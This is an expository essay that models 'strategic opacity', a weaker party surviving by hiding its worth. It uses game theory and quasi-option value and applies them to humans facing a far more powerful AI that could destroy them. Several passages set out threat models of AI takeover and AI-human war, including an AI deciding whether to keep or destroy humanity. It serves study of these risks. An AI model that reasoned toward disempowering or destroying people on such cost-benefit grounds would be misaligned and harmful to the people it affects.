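# Strategic opacity: can a weaker party survive by hiding what it is worth?

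## The idea and a simple model for testing it

Strategic opacity means deliberately keeping a stronger party uncertain about the contents or value of something it could destroy. Suppose a man with a sealed chest lives on a plot of ground that a far more powerful neighbour wants for a barn. She bears him no ill will, but she can burn him out and destroy the chest whenever she likes, and he cannot fight her off or get help. She does not know what is in the chest. It may hold instruments that would be worth a great deal to her if he is alive to work them, or it may hold nothing. He has to decide whether to show her what is inside or keep her uncertain.

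Several fields bear on this problem, though no single paper founded its study. Decision theory covers choices that nobody can undo, and information economics covers what people infer from each other's behaviour. Scholars of conflict have written about the weapons that states reveal and conceal. People in online forums have asked what might lead a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) to leave humans alive. These literatures use different vocabularies, so it helps to put their arguments into one small model.

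### When to keep and when to destroy

The neighbour is the stronger party, who can destroy the other at will, and the owner is the weaker party, who cannot prevent it. V is what the neighbour gains from letting a valuable owner survive, and D is what she gains from destroying him, which here is the use of his ground. In the running example, V is 100 and D is 15. She assigns probability p to his being worth V rather than zero.

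| | Chest is valuable (probability p) | Chest is worthless (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the owner | 100 | 0 |
| Destroy the owner | 15 | 15 |

Keeping him brings her 100 × p on average. Destroying him brings 15 whatever the chest holds. Without further information, then, she keeps him only if pV is at least D, which means that p must be at least D/V, or 0.15. At p = 0.10 keeping is worth 10 and she burns the house. At p = 0.20 it is worth 20 and he lives. (At exactly 0.15 she is indifferent, and the convention here is that she spares him.)

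The p he needs depends only on the ratio of D to V, not on how much he wants to live. If the ground were worth 40 to her, he would need a p of 0.40. If it were worth more than 100, no belief about the chest could save him.

Suppose the neighbour faces a hundred such owners, all alike from the outside, and knows that twenty of the chests are valuable. She spares all hundred owners if every lid stays shut, but only twenty if every lid opens. If only ten chests are valuable, she destroys everyone when the lids are shut and spares ten owners when they are open. In both cases, the owner of a valuable chest would survive by showing what is inside, so secrecy can help only the owners of empty chests, as it does in the first case.

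This result is awkward for anyone who recommends concealment to a party of real worth. But it relies on two assumptions that favour openness, that the owner can prove what he has and that the contents are worth as much to the neighbour after she has seen them as before. The model also makes her decide once, today. Destruction is final, while she can reverse a decision to spare him tomorrow, and the rule leaves out the value of waiting. Economists call this quasi-option value, the gain from delaying an irreversible act because information may arrive in the meantime. The model also doesn't yet let her pay for an inspection, and it assumes that the chest may be empty but never dangerous.

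### What the stronger party believes

The owner cannot change V or D, but p is a belief, and his behaviour can change it. This makes the problem a game, and it raises a difficulty that held up game theory for some time. The neighbour's choice depends on what she thinks the owner has. His choice depends on what he thinks she thinks, her choice then depends on what she expects him to think about that, and so on without end.

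Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, replaced the endless chain of guesses with one set of odds that every player knows. In this model, a lottery held before play begins fixes each player's "type", meaning the private facts about that player, and each player sees only part of the outcome. Here the lottery gives the owner a valuable chest with probability p and a worthless one otherwise, and only he looks inside.

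The device relies on assumptions that a frightened owner may not meet. In most of Harsanyi's paper, the players' beliefs all derive from the same basic odds, so the owner knows the p from which the neighbour starts. A real owner might not know whether p is above or below 0.15. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), game theorists who use the approach also assume by convention that every player chooses the best strategy given his or her beliefs and that nobody allows for irrationality in the others.

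The neighbour updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, which weighs each possibility by how well it predicts what she has just seen. Say she starts with a probability of p = 0.20 that the chest is valuable, and it begins to rain. She knows from experience that owners of valuable chests cover them with oilcloth nine times in ten, and owners of empty ones three times in ten. Out of 100 owners, 18 of the 20 with valuable chests will put out a cloth, and so will 24 of the 80 with empty ones. If she sees a cloth, her probability rises to 18/42, about 0.43. If she sees none, it falls to 2/58, about 0.03, and the chest is burned.

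Owners of empty chests will notice this and buy oilcloth. Once they all have it, she can learn nothing from the cloth and is back at 0.20. Economists call this pooling, because valuable and worthless parties behave alike and the stronger party cannot tell them apart. Ohio State University's lecture notes *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* describe the opposite case, separation, in which different types choose different actions and the observer can infer the type from the action. An equilibrium in such a game is a set of strategies and beliefs in which no owner could do better by behaving differently, given how she will react. Her reaction must also be the best one given what she believes, and her beliefs must fit how owners actually behave.

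The model may have several equilibria. If cloth is cheap and everybody uses it, she may take a bare chest for an empty one, and that belief keeps everybody buying cloth. In another equilibrium, nobody uses cloth and she spares them all at 0.20. Bayes' rule does not determine what she should conclude from an act that she expected nobody to perform, and lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give this as the reason that signalling games often have many equilibria. The owner's safety when he hides the contents of his chest therefore depends partly on what his neighbour would conclude if he didn't hide them.

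### Existence, contents and worth

An owner can hide that he has a chest, what it contains, or what the contents are worth to his neighbour. These have different effects, though people tend to call them all "keeping a secret".

He cannot deter her by hiding the chest's existence. If he buries it and never mentions it, she has no reason to think the plot holds anything but soil, so her p is effectively zero and she clears the ground. Burial may protect a chest from thieves, and a person nobody notices may escape harm altogether. But a stronger party that already means to destroy him will hesitate only if it thinks it might lose something of value by doing so.

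Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, illustrate the point with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. The Soviet Union has secretly built a machine that will automatically destroy all life on Earth after an American nuclear attack. A rogue American general attacks, and when the Soviet ambassador explains the machine, another general dismisses the story as a trick. Green and Long conclude that real secret weapons are useless for deterrence while they stay hidden, that merely announcing them is likely to meet disbelief, and that demonstrating them may teach the adversary how to counter them. The chest owner who claims to have treasure once the torch is lit has the same problem as the ambassador. Every owner would make that claim, so it does not change p.

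Sometimes a party can escape this by showing what a thing does and hiding how it works. Green and Long give the example of American stealth aircraft in the 1980s. By their account, the United States let the Soviets learn that stealth worked while misleading them about its nature, and in 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to defeat it. This is decent evidence that the secret held but much weaker evidence of deterrence, and Green and Long say only that the partial revelation may have helped. The campaign also relied on false information, which goes beyond opacity. In an honest version, the owner could show one fine piece of work that only his instruments could have produced, while keeping the chest closed. His neighbour would then know that the chest is worth having, but not what is in it.

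She may also see the contents but be unable to judge their worth, as when he opens the lid and she finds a bundle of papers in a language she cannot read. He may not be able to judge their worth either, since it depends on her purposes, not his. This uncertainty is strategic only if he could clear it up and chooses not to.

### Threats, defences and lies

Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) lists four means by which a state may keep others from attacking it: the threat of punishment, defences that deny the attacker any benefit, entanglement, and norms. Opacity differs from punishment and defence in the model. If the owner has a cousin who will certainly take revenge, and the neighbour loses 10 as a result, her net gain from destroying him, D, falls from 15 to 5, and the threshold for sparing him falls from 0.15 to 0.05. A wall has the same effect if she must lose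 10 to breach it. Opacity leaves D at 15 and works only through her belief that she might lose something by destroying him, so a party with no defences and no one to avenge it can still use it.

Entanglement is the closest concept to strategic opacity. Nye uses the word for ties that mean a successful attack would harm the attacker too. The attacker may then hold back "because it has something highly valuable to lose", even if it faces no defence or retaliation. In 2009, for instance, the Chinese military wanted the government to sell off dollar holdings in retaliation for American arms sales to Taiwan. The central bank objected that China itself would lose heavily, and the government sided with the bank. Strategic opacity is a form of entanglement in which the stronger party has to guess how much it would lose, whereas the central bank had some idea of the sum at stake.

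Sceptics sometimes call such restraint "self-deterrence" and treat it as a mistake. Nye cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, whose example is British leaders who were deterred by the imagined danger that German bombers would destroy London as soon as war broke out. Nye answers that self-restraint can also rest on an accurate calculation of interest, as it does for the neighbour at p = 0.20. She will spare many empty chests, each time giving up her barn for nothing, but she has the odds right and her decision is correct.

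Writers do not always separate threats from opacity. In *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, an open letter asking a future AI to spare humanity, Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2023) argue that the AI may later discover reasons to want humans around, which is an argument about p. They also warn that somebody may have planted hidden code that will harm the AI if it turns on its makers. This warning is a threat of punishment with uncertain odds, and it would have the same force if humans were worth nothing.

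On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes is false, intending that person to believe it. An owner who says nothing makes no statement and so does not lie, unless silence counts as a statement by agreement. In a 1987 California case, for example, the court treated a prospective juror's failure to raise his hand as a negative answer, which made him guilty of perjury. Some scholars count any withholding of information with intent to deceive as lying, but this is a minority view. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, maintains that every reasonable definition of a lie requires an insincere statement.

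Strategic opacity is harder to distinguish from deception. Carson roughly defines deception as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, which does not require a false statement. The man who drapes oilcloth over an empty chest says nothing untrue, but he hopes his neighbour will overrate it. Silence need not have that aim. It may leave her with the odds she already had, which may be correct. In the strict sense, strategic opacity covers withholding information without trying to create a false belief, and garbling, which makes a signal less informative by adding noise without stating anything false. Kirk (2026), in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, also separates opacity from misreporting, but uses "strategic opacity" for blurring a signal that all the players share.

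### Three views of the owner's position

Some argue that the owner should conceal what the chest is worth, because a prudent neighbour will not burn something she may later learn to value. Defenders of openness reply that she may guess too low, and that an owner with something to offer does better to prove it and strike a bargain. Others think that neither policy matters once the gap in power is large enough. A commenter on the 2023 letter, writing in the voice of the AI, grants that it might keep humans for a while in case they prove useful, but warns, "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long". Supporters still argue that the stronger party should wait, and *Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025) repeats the argument in a revised version of the letter. If the commenter is right, though, the neighbour will eventually work out what the chest is worth even if the owner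 never opens it.

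## The case for concealment: do not destroy what you may later learn to value

The owner's neighbour will eventually work out what the chest is worth, and the best argument for concealment depends on this. If she expects to find out, she has a reason not to burn the chest today, since she could never undo it.

### What a year's delay is worth

At p = 0.10, the neighbour burns the house if she has to decide today. But suppose she can wait a year. Waiting costs her 1 in rent for someone else's barn, and by the end of the year she will know what is in the chest.

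| | Chest is valuable (10%) | Chest is worthless (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy now | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Keep for good without learning | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait a year, learn, then decide | 99 | 14 | 22.5 |

Waiting brings her an average of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 15 − 1 = 22.5, so she waits, even though nine times in ten she will burn the house anyway, a year later. She doesn't have to be kind or even cautious to choose this, because she is only comparing averages.

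Her uncertainty protects him. If she knew that the chest was worth exactly 10 to her, the average value of keeping him would be the same, but no news could change her mind, so she would burn the house at once. A one-in-ten chance that the chest is worth 100 gives him a year. An owner whose chest is worth a moderate amount may therefore do better if she thinks it holds either a fortune or nothing.

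The prospect of learning also lowers the p he needs. When p is below 0.15, knowing the truth is worth p × (V − D) to her, because p is the chance that the truth will stop her from destroying something worth 85 more to her intact. At p = 0.10 that comes to 8.5. She will wait if this value exceeds the cost of 1, so he needs a p above only about 0.012, compared with 0.15 without the delay.

### Wild corn and quasi-option value

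Economists first worked this out for wild land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, studied planners who must decide whether to develop a place when nobody can undo the development and nobody yet knows what the place is worth untouched. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restated the model with two periods. The planner can develop the tract now, or leave it and choose again later. In one version she learns the value of preservation before the later choice, and in the other she learns nothing. Quasi-option value is the difference between what leaving the land alone today is worth to her in the two versions:

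quasi-option value = (average payoff if she learns first and then takes the best action) − (best average payoff if she never learns)

For the chest, this is 23.5 − 15 = 8.5. The rent drops out because she pays it for the year's delay whether or not she learns anything. The figure can never be negative, since a planner can always ignore what she learns and do what she would have done anyway.

The original applications were wilderness and endangered species. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, give the example of a wild relative of corn found in a remote part of Mexico that people were planning to develop. The wild grass is perennial, unlike ordinary corn, which farmers have to plant every year. Fisher and Krutilla estimated that a successful hybrid might save growers in the United States about $4 billion a year, though they call the number "highly conjectural".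 If developers had cleared the land first, nobody would have known what was lost. Hanemann, in *Economics and the Preservation of Biodiversity*, concludes more generally that decision-makers who disregard the value of future information will systematically undervalue conservation.

Fisher and Hanemann estimated values for a version of the corn case. They assumed a 25% chance that preserving the habitat would bring any benefit, with a maximum of $6.82 billion a year. The average future benefits were $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development. A planner who considered only those averages would develop the land if doing so offered any present advantage. If she also allowed for what she might learn, she would develop it only if the present advantage exceeded $0.328 billion.

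Fisher and Hanemann made up some of these inputs, so the example shows how the calculation works better than it shows how large quasi-option value usually is. The grass also could not affect what botanists learned about it, whereas the chest's owner can speed up or slow down his neighbour's learning. Arrow, Fisher and Henry had no reason to ask how he should use that power.

### Why a valuable option may not save him

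Investment theorists have a closely related concept called option value. Robert Pindyck observed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) that a firm that builds a factory usually can't get its money back, but can often put off building until it knows more about prices and costs. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck later defined option value as what the firm gains from being free to invest now or later, compared with having to invest now or never. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, showed that this differs from quasi-option value, although Fisher (1997) had argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the two were the same. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the decision-maker waits, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net gain from waiting, given that she will learn.

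The neighbour's net gain from waiting is 22.5 − 15 = 7.5, which is the quasi-option value of 8.5 minus the year's rent of 1. The owner's life depends on the net gain. If the rent were 10, learning would still be worth 8.5 to the neighbour, but waiting would bring her only 13.5, so she would burn the house for 15 and Dixit and Pindyck's option value would be zero.

The economist A. M. Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative. In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had mistaken it for the whole net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. They also quoted Arrow and Fisher's statement that an irreversible act may still be the right one. So the argument doesn't require the neighbour to keep every box she finds. At p = 0.01, learning the truth is worth only 0.85 to her, less than a year's rent, so she builds her barn.

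### A secret she expects to learn

The assumption that she will certainly learn the truth within the year is generous. Let L be the chance that she does. If she learns nothing, she still believes p = 0.10 and burns the house, having wasted the rent. Waiting then brings her 14 + 8.5L, which is more than the 15 she gets from burning it now only if L is above about 12%.

At L = 0 she gets 14 from waiting and 15 from burning. If she will never be able to open the chest or judge what is in it, she can treat it as worth 10 and has no reason to delay. Economists agree. Fisher wrote that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting, and the OECD's *Quasi-option value* says that delay gains nothing if the ignorance "cannot be resolved". *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), written for the effective altruism movement, adds that being free to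 reverse a decision is no use to people who can't find out whether they were wrong.

Opacity therefore has no quasi-option value if nobody can ever lift it. The strategy works only if the stronger party expects to learn the secret. If the owner tells her that the chest is sealed for ever, he loses his best argument, so he would do better to give her some reason to think that she will know what is inside by harvest.

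The threshold stays at 12% if she can renew the delay every year. Suppose she pays 1 in rent each year, with the same chance L of learning the truth, and learns nothing from a year without news. She will then wait 1/L years on average for information worth 8.5, so waiting is worthwhile only if the average wait is shorter than eight and a half years. If the owner of an empty chest could control how fast the truth came out, he would keep the average wait just under that limit, because she would burn the house immediately if it were any longer.

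An owner who can prove that his chest is valuable still does better to open it. If he keeps it shut and she has an even chance of learning the truth within her one year, he has an even chance of dying when the contents would have saved him. The argument is much stronger for an owner who can't yet prove his worth, perhaps because his instruments are half finished or because he doesn't know what his papers would mean to her. But that owner is asking for time, not deliberately hiding anything. We would need some further reason to think that showing the contents would hurt a party that can prove its worth before recommending that it conceal them.

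Permanent secrecy can still protect the owner of an empty chest if p starts above 0.15. But she then spares him because she has a good opinion of owners in general, not because of quasi-option value.

### Why she would want to know

The argument also assumes that the neighbour will want the information when it comes. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that she should, if it is free. He compared choosing among several acts now with making an observation first and then choosing among the same acts. An agent's expected payoff is never lower if she observes first, and it is higher if there is any chance that the observation will change her choice. This is because, whatever she sees, she can still do what she would have done without looking, and she will do something else only when the new odds favour it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the reasoning back to an unpublished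 note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

Even inconclusive evidence can be worth waiting for. Suppose the neighbour, again starting at p = 0.10, waits for rain to see who covers his chest with oilcloth. As before, owners do so nine times in ten if the chest is valuable and three times in ten if it is empty. Out of 100 owners, 9 of the 10 with valuable chests will use a cloth, and so will 27 of the 90 with empty ones. Seeing a cloth raises her probability to 9/36, or 0.25, and she spares the owner. Seeing a bare chest lowers her probability to 1/64, and she burns the chest. She collects 900 from the owners she spares and 960 from the rest, an average of 18.6 per owner. The evidence is worth 3.6 to her, which is less than half the value of the full truth but enough to justify a delay that costs 1.

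Now suppose owners of empty chests get better at imitation, and six in ten put out a cloth. That makes 54 of the 90, so a cloth raises her probability only to 9/63, or about 0.14. This is below 0.15, so she would burn the chest whether or not its owner puts out a cloth. The rain can no longer change her decision, so she doesn't wait for it.

This is a case of a general result in *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993): adding noise to a source of evidence can't make it more valuable to the person who relies on it. Garbling is an honest way to be opaque, but below the threshold it works against the owner because it reduces what his neighbour can gain by waiting. Graham-Tomasi also points out that the mere prospect of better research on tropical forests favours conserving them, even though the research may show that they are worth less than people now think. Such bad news doesn't have to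 be unlikely for the argument to hold.

Good's proof assumes that the agent maximises her expected payoff and updates by Bayes' rule. It also assumes that observing takes nothing she cares about, including effort and peace of mind, and doesn't affect the facts on which the success of her acts depends. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, considers the conclusion plainly false as a general claim and attributes the problem to the proof's assumptions. A chest could violate them if light might ruin its contents, or if its owner might run off with his instruments when he sees her watching. An agent that doesn't maximise an expected payoff, as some AI systems may not, might place no value on learning at all. The theorem covers only free information, so it doesn't settle whether she would pay to have the lid forced.

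### What else the argument needs

The argument works only if destruction is hard to undo. Fisher and Krutilla give the example of the geysers in Yellowstone National Park. If Congress protects them, a later Congress can repeal the law, but if a power company taps the hot water for electricity, the underground pressure falls until the geysers stop permanently. They add that restoration doesn't have to be impossible, so long as it is slow or expensive enough.

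In the chest example, suppose the neighbour could burn the house today and still learn the truth next year. If the chest had been valuable, she could then give up her barn and restore everything at a cost of R. Burning first would bring her 23.5 − 0.1R on average, compared with 22.5 for waiting, so she would burn first whenever restoration cost less than 10. Stored copies of whatever she destroyed might lower the cost that far.

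She must also be able to learn without destroying. Fisher and Hanemann contrast research on wild plants, which scientists can do while the forest stands, with offshore oil, where a company may have to drill to find out whether there is any. If she can only find out what a chest holds by burning the house, she learns nothing by waiting. A hundred owners are worse off still if their chests all came from one workshop and are either all valuable or all empty, because she can burn one house and then know what to do with the other ninety-nine.

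The proof also covers only all-or-nothing choices, such as burning a house or leaving it alone. Fisher and Krutilla note that Hanemann found no such general result when the planner may develop any fraction of a tract. A neighbour who could take half the plot and leave the chest standing would need a separate calculation.

The cost of waiting must also be low. At p = 0.10 and with certain learning, the neighbour will accept any cost below 8.5, but delay sometimes causes losses beyond rent. The OECD discusses the argument that governments should delay controlling greenhouse gases until the science improves, and replies that the damage grows while they wait and may itself be irreversible. The neighbour would face a similar problem if a rival were about to seize the plot.

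Finally, the possible gain has to be large, because uncertainty does not protect something that might be only slightly more useful than a barn. At p = 0.10, even if learning is certain, V must exceed 25 before a year's rent is worth paying.

There is little evidence on how much this matters in real decisions. The OECD cites a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica, in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. It also cites a survey about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, in which people valued the chance to wait a year and learn more at over 75% of what they would otherwise have paid for cleaner water. But the survey had only 158 respondents, and its question was hypothetical. The Costa Rican result seems the better guide for the owner, since it suggests that his neighbour's estimate of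 V will usually matter more to her than the value of finding out.

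## The case for openness: hidden worth makes bargains fail

The neighbour's estimate of the chest may decide whether its owner lives, so defenders of openness tell him to correct it and strike a bargain. So far she could only keep him or destroy him, but she could also name a price for leaving him alone. Most conflicts of interest end in some kind of deal because fighting wastes things both sides could have shared. On this view, secrets are one of the main reasons deals fail, and an owner who hides his worth gives up his best chance of survival.

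### Why people fight when a deal would suit both

The standard version of the argument comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. He imagines two people who can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. They can also go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each on average. Because it would waste $40 in total, there are many possible splits that both would prefer to war, including any that gives each of them at least $31.

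That room disappears if both are sure they would win. Each then expects $80 from war, and no split of $100 gives them both that much. But they can't both be right, and Fearon follows Harsanyi in arguing that rational people with the same information should agree on the odds. If they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't. Private information alone doesn't explain a war, because the two sides could share it and avoid fighting. Fearon therefore looks for the cause in "whatever it is that prevents its disclosure", which he says is each side's incentive to misrepresent its position. If looking strong or determined brings better terms, weak or hesitant states will try to look that way too, so no state can rely on what another says.

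The argument assumes that the parties can divide what they are fighting over and that they don't enjoy gambling. Fearon's other explanation for war, the commitment problem, applies even to parties with no secrets. Gartzke, in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), replied that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. On his account, whether a particular crisis ends in war is a matter of chance. Secrets may therefore make bargaining failure possible without making it likely.

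Unlike Fearon's states, the owner of the chest would certainly lose a fight. A deal is still possible, because a fire would destroy the contents of the chest, which he could otherwise hand over. If the ground is worth 5 to the neighbour and he has 20 in the chest, any payment between 5 and 20 leaves them both better off than a fire would, but she doesn't know he has 20.

### A demand for tribute

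Suppose the neighbour has found another site for her barn, so destroying an owner now brings her only 5. Rich owners have 60 in their chests and poor owners have 20, and she can't tell them apart. She makes a single demand for tribute and destroys any owner who doesn't pay.

If she demands 20, every owner pays and lives. If she demands 60, rich owners pay and live, but poor owners can't pay, so they die and she gets only 5. If p is the chance that an owner is rich, demanding 60 brings her 60p + 5(1 − p) on average, which is more than 20 when p is above 15/55, or about 27%. The table shows what she collects from a hundred owners.

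| | 50 rich, 50 poor | 20 rich, 80 poor |
|---|---|---|
| Demand 60 from everyone | 3,250 | 1,600 |
| Demand 20 from everyone | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Look in every chest and take what it holds | 4,000 | 2,800 |

When half the owners are rich, she demands 60 from everyone and burns the houses of the fifty who are poor. If she had known who was poor, she would have taken 20 from each of them and let them live. Secrecy therefore costs her 750 and gets the poor owners killed. The rich gain nothing from it, because they hand over all 60 either way.

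When only twenty owners are rich, she demands 20 and nobody dies. Secrecy now reduces her take by 800, but none of it is wasted, because the rich owners keep 40 each.

In the simple model, the neighbour couldn't charge an owner more after seeing what was in his chest, so secrecy could help only owners whose chests were empty. Here she can, so secrecy may help rich owners but may also cause poor ones to die.

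A poor owner will plead poverty. But if she believed such pleas, every rich owner would make one and save 40, so she ignores them all. This is Fearon's incentive to misrepresent, and it is hardest on owners who tell the truth. Opening the chest may not help a poor owner either, because it would prove that he has 20 but not that he has nothing more under the floor.

He is also in more danger if his ground is worth more to the neighbour. If it were still worth 15 to her, she would demand 60 whenever p was above 11%. If it were worth 20 or more, she would always demand 60.

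The example relies on her carrying out her threat. When an owner refuses, she learns that he is poor, and she could then ask him for 20 instead of burning the house for 5. But if owners expected a second offer, the rich would refuse the first one too, so she has a reason never to make a second.

Rich owners can even gain by becoming poorer. Manea and Maskin (2020) describe a seller whose buyer is equally likely to value a good at 7 or at 3. The seller's best price is 7, which loses the sale half the time. If the higher value falls to 5, the best price is 3, the buyer always accepts, and the average combined gain rises from 3.5 to 4. The same can happen with tribute. When 30% of owners are rich, the neighbour demands 60. If each rich owner threw away 10, and she knew that nobody had more than 50 left, she would do better to demand 20. The poor would live, and the rich would keep 30 instead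 of nothing.

### Secrets on both sides

The neighbour could always have prevented the deaths by asking for less, but when both sides have secrets, there may be no such remedy. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller and a buyer of a single object, each of whom knows only what it is worth to them. They proved that, in general, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does without an outside subsidy. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, notes that the result applies when the gains from trade are uncertain. If both parties knew from the start that a particular price would suit them, they could trade at that price.

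*Efficient Bilateral Trade* explains why the procedure fails. People reveal their true valuations only if honesty leaves them at least as well off as lying, and the gains from trade are too small to reward both sides for honesty. In the tribute example, the reward is the 40 that rich owners keep when the demand is low. The neighbour can afford this reward because only the owners have a secret. But if they don't know what their ground is worth to her, she has a reason to exaggerate its value, just as they have a reason to understate their wealth. An owner with 20 might then offer 10, believing she would take it, and die because she wanted 12.

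The theorem doesn't imply that most deals fail. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that the parties lose at most half of the possible gains to private information if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value. That is somewhat reassuring in an ordinary market, but less so where every failed deal means a death. The theorem also assumes that an extra coin is worth the same to people however many they have, which is hardly true of a man paying for his life.

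### Bargaining between humans and AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) applies Fearon's model to AI and argues that information failures would be unusually likely. Nobody knows how to convert an AI system's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war. The two sides have never fought, and a war between them might be decided by control of data instead of territory. Biological weapons may do nothing to software. AI systems also find their own strategies during training, so people have little insight into how these systems would pursue a goal, and the systems often behave unpredictably in new situations.

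Goldstein accepts that this shows only that the odds would be hard to estimate, and that both sides might still make the same guess. But he thinks humans and AI systems may analyse the same data differently. People who see AI as a docile tool may also put their own chance of winning at 100% and see no need to bargain. And either side may bluff, which could have a larger effect than usual when the other has so little to check it against. He recommends that people measure AI capabilities more carefully and design AI systems to analyse information in similar ways to humans.

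These arguments concern who would win, which the owner and his neighbour already know, whereas she is unsure what he is worth. Most of Goldstein's examples also describe human ignorance about AI. They give less reason to think that a powerful AI would be ignorant about humans, who have left a long written record of themselves. He limits his analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power because a much stronger party would have little to lose by fighting, like a person stepping on an anthill, and strategic models of conflict wouldn't apply.

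In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a way to make bargaining work. In their model, humans and AI systems can either attack or ignore each other. Each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets zero. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A treaty wouldn't help, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

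One proposal would let AI systems make contracts, own property and bring lawsuits. Courts could then enforce a small exchange, such as a new vaccine for some computing time, and the parties could go on to make another. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges bring each side 5,001, which is more than either could get from a surprise attack. This doesn't guarantee peace, since each side should still attack if it expects the other to. The parties must also expect trade to last. If the chance that any given exchange will be the last is above 0.06%, the average total falls below 5,000.

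Trade is a strong argument for openness, because a craftsman who hides his skill gets no work. Salib and Goldstein expect markets to supply much of the information. People could learn from prices which human services AI systems valued, and the systems would have a reason to tell people what they wanted. Salib and Goldstein also oppose broad privacy rights for AI systems, because the systems could use them to develop new powers in secret. They write that compromise becomes harder and violence more likely when two sides can't estimate each other's strength. But that argument is about hidden strength, which may provoke an attack for reasons that don't apply to hidden worth.

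The proposal is meant for moderately powerful AI. Salib and Goldstein set aside "high-power" systems, which could reliably overpower humanity. If those come first, they write, "We are dead either way", whether or not AIs have rights. They don't count every superintelligence as high-power. An AI that is better than humans at every task may still gain from trading with them, because computing power it uses on lesser tasks can't go to the things it values most. It could, for example, have people maintain its server farms.

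This reason to trade disappears if the AI has practically unlimited resources, if humans can do nothing useful for it, or if keeping them alive uses a scarce resource such as energy. In the model, V is then below D, and an owner who proves exactly what he is worth only gives his neighbour information the neighbour would otherwise have had to find out himself.

### Experiments with language models

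Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested how much bargainers should know about each other. They had copies of the same language model bargain with each other, told each copy to maximise its own gains, and repeated the test with ten models. With the least information, each copy knew only its own values. With coarse information, it also knew something general about the other copy's values, such as which of two goods the other preferred. With full information, it knew the other copy's exact values.

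In the game closest to the tribute example, a seller and a buyer bargained over the price of one good. The coarse information was whether any price could benefit both. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 bargained with itself for up to four messages, it reached agreement 70% of the time with coarse information and 93.3% with full information. But full information also made the deals more lopsided. The average deal fell from 0.84 to 0.24 on a scale where an equal split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.36.

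With only two messages, one side makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it. GPT-5.1 sellers with full information took 97.3% of the gains when they made the offer and 0.4% when they received it. Similarly, when the neighbour can see into every chest, she spares everyone and takes everything. Longer talks often led to fairer terms. With six messages, full information improved the overall score for seven of the ten models, counting a failure to agree as zero.

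In a second game, the agents swapped two kinds of goods. Full information lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum, but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. When they knew the other side's exact values, several models made more counteroffers that increased their own share but shrank the total. With ten kinds of goods, where beneficial swaps were harder to find, full information raised the gains of nine of the ten models.

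Openness did worst in the third game. Three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time and couldn't revise it. With full information, sellers asked for more, most buyers offered less, and many profitable sales didn't happen. Claude Opus 5.5's gains fell from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum, and those of xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 97.4% to 62.1%.

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured how much a negotiator loses by revealing its limit. A simple rule-following agent, bargaining for a client, secured 70% of the available gain on average. When Liu added one sentence stating the worst terms the client would accept, the agent secured none. The setup guaranteed this result, because Liu had programmed the other side to offer exactly those terms once it heard them. Liu notes that today's language models often fail to exploit such information, but the 17 models in the study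 still revealed their client's limit in between 2% and 80% of negotiations.

These results apply only loosely to survival. In these games, agents who fail to agree keep what they had and lose only the possible gains. For an owner who will burn without a deal, failure is far worse than a bad price, so he should care more about GPT-5.1's 23-point rise in agreements than about the lopsided terms. He should also worry that openness led to fewer deals in the auctions.

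The agents also needed each other's consent, and neither could take what it wanted by force. The experimenters vouched for the information they gave out, so nobody had to prove it or wonder whether it was true. The results show what may happen once a party has proved its worth, but they provide little evidence about whether a party can prove it.

Erdogan and colleagues also tried a mediator, another copy of the model told to maximise the total gains. When it knew both sides' exact values and proposed a swap for them to accept or reject, the total gains were close to the maximum. Agents that bargained directly in the same markets did better with coarse information than with full information.

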